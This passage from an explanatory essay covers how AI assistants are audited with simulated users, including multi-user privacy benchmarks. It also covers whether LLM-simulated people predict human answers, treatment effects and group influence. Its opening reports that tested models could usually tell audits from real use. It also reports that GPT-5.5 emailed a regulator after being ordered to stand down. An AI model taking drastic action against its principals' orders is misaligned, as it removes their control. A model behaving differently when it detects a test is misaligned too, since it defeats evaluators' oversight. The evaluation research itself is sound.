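More realistic surroundings also make tests harder to recognize. An add-on called Dish runs the assistant inside the software that real coding agents use. In coding scenarios, it raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. In five other coding scenarios, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, which raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. All these rates are well below 50%, so the models could still usually identify the test.

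Greater realism also changes which failures an audit finds. In ordinary audits, the user often announced a harmful aim and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often when the auditor hid the harm in routine work or built up to it gradually. GPT-5.5's behavior was less concerning in the realistic audits. Many of its failures in ordinary audits were drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, taken after it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could reach nobody else. The realistic audits never combined those conditions.

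### Secrets and conflicts among several users

Few tests still exist for assistants that serve several people with conflicting interests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, call theirs the first systematic study. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) points out that many assistants are still designed around one user. This is one reason for the shortage of tests. The usual chat format has a single "user" role, so a developer has to combine everyone's messages under it and add names.

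In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the assistant guards confidential information such as salaries. Some simulated users have permission to see it, and others falsely claim to. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, a decline that a test with only one request would have missed. An assistant could get a high privacy score by refusing everyone, so it also matters whether it helps users who do have permission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping these users, compared with 84.1 for Sonnet 5. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9.

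*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to Dana's secret. The assistant speaks for one employee in 562 simulated workplace chats and knows private facts about that person, such as a health condition. Each chat ends with a question from a colleague, and a careless answer could reveal the secret. A note tells the assistant who shouldn't learn it. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14% of cases when only one colleague would see the reply, and in 27% when the whole group would. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10% and 23%.

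A group is harder because each message has to suit everyone who reads it. If Dana had told the assistant about her job, the assistant could mention the job to Luis privately but not in the group chat with Petra. It could still use the information by suggesting a guesthouse without giving the reason.

Ruzzetti and colleagues compare MuPPET with ten other privacy benchmarks, only one of which fully covers disclosure to a group. MuPPET scores a single reply at the end of a finished conversation, so it can't show whether Petra would get the secret out of the assistant with follow-up questions. Neither study tests a side agreement like Luis's promise.

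### What a failure or a clean result means

As in the customer-service tests, a single failure confirmed in the transcript shows that an assistant can fail. A developer should also ask whether a real conversation could take the same course. GPT-5.5's emails to regulators are real failures, but they may happen only in rare circumstances.

The share of simulated conversations that fail is not an estimate for real users. The overall failure rate is

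p = Σ q(s) · f(s),

where q(s) is how common situation s is and f(s) is how often the assistant fails in it. Suppose an assistant fails in 40% of conversations with delusional users and 0.1% of others. A test in which half the users are delusional gives a failure rate of about 20%. If only 0.07% of real users are delusional, the real rate is about 0.13%. Testers choose q(s) themselves, usually to include many dangerous situations, and f(s) is accurate only if the simulated users behave like real ones. SAFE-Teen's 43.3% therefore doesn't mean that chatbots fail teenagers in 43.3% of ordinary conversations.

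A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulated user may have missed a problem. Gupta and colleagues gave a model the quirk of growing more excitable during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the simulated user, the model scored only about one point higher for this behaviour than a normal model, compared with about six points higher with other simulators. A tester who relied on GPT-5 might have concluded the quirk was absent. A test without vulnerable personas would likewise miss the targeted manipulation described earlier.

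An assistant that passes every simulated conversation may still fail in rare cases. If it passes all 300 independent conversations in a test, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of conversations of that kind with those simulated users. The test doesn't set that limit for real users. Even a 1% failure rate could affect many people. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is 1,500 people for every million users, and an assistant that failed 1% of them would fail 15 people a week.

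## What can simulated conversations tell us about human social behaviour?

Social scientists who simulate people may make claims of very different strength. A simulation might predict how people answer questions, such as whether they think taxes are too high. It might predict the average effect of an intervention, such as how far a leaflet shifts opinion on taxes. Or it might reproduce how people influence each other, so that simulated people change their minds after talking to each other about as often as real people would. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a simulation could predict everyone's answers before a discussion correctly and still be wrong about how the discussion changes them.

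### Predicting answers

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of digital twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The researchers then put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person would. The original version of the paper reported 85% accuracy, calculated by dividing how often the twin's answers matched the person's by how often the person gave the same answers two weeks later.

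A later revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gives the plain percentages and several comparisons.

| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

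On the relative scale, the best twin scores 92%, but giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline (59.3% before scaling) and the top of the scale (79.5%) a twin covers. Interviews and surveys together cover about two thirds of the gap, and demographics about 5%. Many simulations still describe people only by age, sex, race and party, which is almost no help in predicting how an individual will answer.

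The participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone or entrust to them. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict these choices. The twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that every participant would make the average choice. The twins chose too much like players who only want to maximise their earnings. These games were the part of the study closest to social interaction, so the result is a bad sign for using such twins to simulate conversations.

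*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. The Columbia University group built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only demographics and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

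The twins did better at telling people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20 across outcomes, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. That is still low, since it means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people. The average answer across all twins was off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from asking only ten real people.

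I think the results differ mainly because the two studies' questions overlapped to different degrees with what the twins had been told. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about things that their 500 questions had mostly not covered. The model may matter too, since most of the Columbia results come from GPT-4.1, but the team got no better results with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody has reported how twins based on the newest models do on the Columbia questions.

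Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that estimates how groups of Europeans answer opinion surveys. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. For unseen questions from surveys it had already seen, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, a small improvement over the 5.6% from using the national figure for every group.

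### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In a survey experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and the difference between their average answers is the treatment effect. Researchers can estimate this effect with simulated respondents. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tried this on 70 US experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate a representative sample under each condition, then subtracted the average answers to estimate each effect.

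The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as well as people's pooled forecasts did. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the same work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation remained high for studies that had not appeared by the model's training cutoff. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable with those of expert forecasters.

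However, the predicted effects were too large, about twice the real ones according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. A correlation doesn't show this. As with rankings of assistants, a simulation that doubles every effect can still pick out the best message. But it would mislead a researcher deciding how many participants to recruit, because the number needed is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. A study planned with twice the real d would recruit only a quarter of the participants it needs. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, even the best-informed twins overstated d by a median factor of 4.9, which would reduce recruitment to about one twenty-fourth of the number needed.

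Simulations also do worse on questions about who responds to what. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, and the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a case where an effect depends on another factor, such as when a message works on Petra but backfires with Dana.

The newest evidence is stronger, but it doesn't use simulated people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to forecast the effects directly. The results all came out after the models' training cutoffs. For GPT-6 Astra, the median error over 862 forecasts from 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in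 the other papers. Astra's forecasts were not much inflated either. A line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the sizes were right on average.

This is a real ability to predict what people will do on average, but it doesn't support simulated conversation as a method, because no one was simulated. A model can forecast that a cash grant will raise school attendance without reproducing any family's decision, just as an experienced economist can.

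### Reproducing influence

Claims about influence require human data on what each person heard and how their opinion changed. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides such data from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one controversial topic, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6 and gave a reason. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. After the third round, they privately rated their agreement again.

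The researchers then built a twin of each participant, with that person's demographics, initial rating, reason and first post, and let the twins generate everything else. To measure how far a group converged, they calculated

ΔSD = SD(ratings at the end) − SD(ratings at the start),

where SD is the standard deviation among the four members. If a group moves from 1, 2, 5 and 6 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, its SD falls from 2.06 to 1.12, so ΔSD is −0.94. Real groups moved far less than that.

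| Average ΔSD | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

The simulated groups converged too much, especially in private. The gap in public posts is small compared with the reported standard errors (0.17 for people and 0.14 for Llama), so I wouldn't rely on it alone. But the researchers found the same pattern with two other small models, on new groups and on new topics. For example, one participant still thought at the end that mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires, while their simulated twin announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

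A likely cause is that the twins respond too strongly to their conversation partners. People also moved towards their partner's opinion, but less. Fine-tuning on human discussions reduced this tendency in the twins, and the fine-tuned twin in the news example kept its view. Errors were still larger when the twins continued from their own earlier messages than when they continued a real conversation, and a simulation of people who never met has to build on the twins' own messages.

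In the human half of this study, groups barely converged after about 12 minutes of chat with strangers. The simulated half is a finding about models, not people, and it covers only short chats between two people at a time, so it can't show how four friends would behave in one conversation.

Simulated people can be too agreeable in one game and err the other way in another, so researchers cannot apply the same correction to both. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had groups coordinate their choices to reach a shared goal with limited feedback. People settled into stable behaviour as they gained experience, but the models kept switching, which stopped the group from converging. More detailed feedback also helped the models much less than it helped people.

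Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve open models with published human results in several games. In one game, four players receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Eight of the eleven models tested in this game made first contributions close to people's, but none matched people's final contributions. The final contribution depends on nine rounds of other players' behaviour, so matching it requires a model to reproduce how players influence one another, whereas the first requires only predicting an individual's answer.

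Experiments on conventions have attracted the most attention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten, gained points if its partner picked the same one and lost points otherwise. It remembered only its last five games, and its prompt didn't mention a wider population. The whole population still came to use one letter. Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual copies had shown no initial preference. Once a convention existed, a large enough minority that always used another letter could overturn it.

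People also form conventions in games like this, and a committed minority of about a quarter can overturn them. But populations of very simple programs with a few fixed rules converge in this game too, so convergence is weak evidence that the models work like people. Ashery and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat the models as stand-ins for people, and their finding is about what AI agents might do among themselves. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions -- just not with each other* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people and pairs of models formed conventions but mixed pairs did not, which suggests that people and models form them differently.

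### What the dispute is about

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues (2025) set the ambitious goal of producing simulated data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. They argue that the known problems are tractable. Anthis says in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements.

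The view that simulated conversations can tell us about human social behaviour depends on four premises. Models must know more about people than the published results in their training data. Their errors must be correctable and must not fall mainly on certain groups. Researchers must also be able to tell whether a simulation is right before they have human data for that case, or it would be of no use to them. Critics attack different premises, so one critic can be right even if the others are wrong.

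In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that a model may recognise the naming game from its training data and reproduce the known outcome. Ashery and colleagues, in their *Reply* (2025), accept that leakage is a concern in general but point to results beyond simple consensus, such as the collective preference for certain letters.

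One way to test this is to change a famous game so that the remembered result is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants points should turn down anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Two moved their minimum part of the way there, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no minimum in either version. One had a minimum only in the changed game, and set it where people usually do in the original. That last result looks like memory. The other failures look more like an inability to work out the payoffs, which is a different fault but just as bad for a simulation.

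Bin Tareaf also found that conventions formed quickly partly because every copy saw the names in the same order. When each copy got its own order, conventions took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to form in seven of eight models. A shared order doesn't explain the result of the earlier experiment, because Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for every player.

There is direct evidence of leakage in digital twins. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the Columbia twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Leakage is unlikely to explain Vivalt's forecasts, because the results first became public after the models' training cutoffs. Vivalt accepts that some may have reached the training data anyway, but no model reported recalling any. Leakage is therefore a strong objection to simulations of famous experiments,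 but it does little to support the general claim that models can't predict anything new about people.

Simulated people are too much alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and argues that it limits which claims simulations can support. In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

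Too little variation among simulated people can distort results even when the averages are right, because effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On survey questions, Park and colleagues' demographic twins had only 0.70 of the human standard deviation. With that spread, a correct difference in averages would give an effect size 1/0.70 = 1.43 times the human one. The twins inflated effects far more than this in the five experiments, by a factor of eight, so they must also have reacted too strongly to the treatments.

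In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is worse for some people than a single number indicates. They compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. Models can misportray a group, for instance by giving its members views that outsiders attribute to them, or flatten it by making its members too similar. When a prompt names an identity, the model can also essentialise it by treating it as the reason for everything the person thinks. If Dana's persona begins "an unemployed woman", the model may make her unemployment the subject of every message, even though the real Dana is trying to hide it.

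Wang and colleagues expect newer models trained in the same ways to have the same faults. Later evidence partly supports this. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost little variance with demographic personas, whereas the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 lost a good deal. More information about each person did help. Interviews and surveys together raised the standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human value and narrowed the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The twins also came to resemble the individual more than the demographic stereotype.

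Training also helps. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the match between its predictions for unseen studies and the distribution of human answers by 26%. Anthis and colleagues therefore have a good case on this premise. But the remedies need a lot of data from real people, including people in the groups that models portray badly. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, and their twins still played the economic games no better.

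Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulation studies in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and argue that validation is the central unsolved problem. Fifteen of the studies checked only whether the behaviour seemed believable, and in some cases the judge was a language model. Other studies checked something irrelevant to their question. For example, researchers studying how a change to a social network would affect its users checked whether the simulated posts resembled real ones.

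Researchers who adjust a prompt until the output looks human assume that a more realistic simulation also estimates effects more accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this assumption using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a study of 11 messages about climate change. Three small models simulated each person. The models' answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of two standard regression methods trained on human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the estimated effects was only 0.10.

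The team then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, as a researcher without experimental results would. That prompt, which included examples from similar respondents, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in estimated effects on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt based on a psychological theory made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, but it would not have been chosen by this method.

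The models go wrong partly because they overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with action among real participants, but 0.39 in one model's simulations. These models are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may make smaller errors. But with any model, choosing a prompt because it produces realistic answers doesn't test whether it produces realistic effects.

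Small choices in the set-up leave further room for tuning. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes like this, which keep the information the same, altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. If each change independently had that chance of altering a result, a researcher who tried ten would have a 70% chance of finding at least one that did. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reasonably calls for checking that results are robust before drawing scientific claims from them. Researchers can also settle on the prompt before they see any results, as they already do with an experiment's analysis plan.

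I find the critics' argument about validation the hardest of their arguments to answer. Better models and richer data have reduced the other problems, at least for answers and average effects, where researchers can check simulations against thousands of human results. They have very few such results for influence, and DEBATE's correction for too much agreement would probably make things worse in a game like Maini and colleagues', where the models already fail to settle.

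### What the three friends could show

Suppose a researcher suspects that people with little money agree to plans they can't afford when a richer friend makes the first proposal. The assistant might prevent this by asking everyone for their limit privately and announcing a ceiling without saying whose it is. The researcher simulates the trip chat 200 times with Petra proposing the spa hotel first and 200 times with the ceiling announced first. Each friend needs a separate prompt, because a shared one would include Dana's job and could make Petra considerate based on something she isn't supposed to know.

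Suppose Dana agrees to more than 150 euros in 40% of the chats without the ceiling and 15% of those with it. The researcher now has a directional hypothesis and a way to measure the effect. The transcripts may be even more useful because they could reveal a problem with the ceiling. Petra might ask who can only afford 150 euros, and Dana might have to answer. The ceiling could then expose the person it should protect, and a human study would have to check for that. The researcher should repeat the simulation with another model and with the hotels listed in a different order, and drop the hypothesis if the result disappears.

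Even if the result holds up, it describes simulated friends. The 40% might be too high, because simulated people give in to their partners too easily. It might also be too low, because Petra and Luis would give in too easily to Dana, and a simulated Dana is less likely than a real one to dodge the question. We can't tell from the simulation which error is larger.

To find out whether the ceiling works, the researcher has to recruit real groups of friends with unequal budgets, randomly assign them to plan with or without it, and have them pay for the trip. If the simulated difference were accurate, 47 groups in each condition would give the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If the real difference were half as large, with 27.5% of people overspending instead of 15%, the study would need about 221 groups in each condition, or more than 1,300 people in total.

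Only the human study could show why Dana agreed. The simulated Dana's embarrassment about money was written into her persona, so it can't count as a discovery. A real participant might say in a private interview afterwards that she wanted the spa weekend and planned to borrow the money, or that she agreed because she expected Luis to object for her. The researcher would also have to contact the groups again after the trip to find out who cancelled and whether the friends still plan holidays together.
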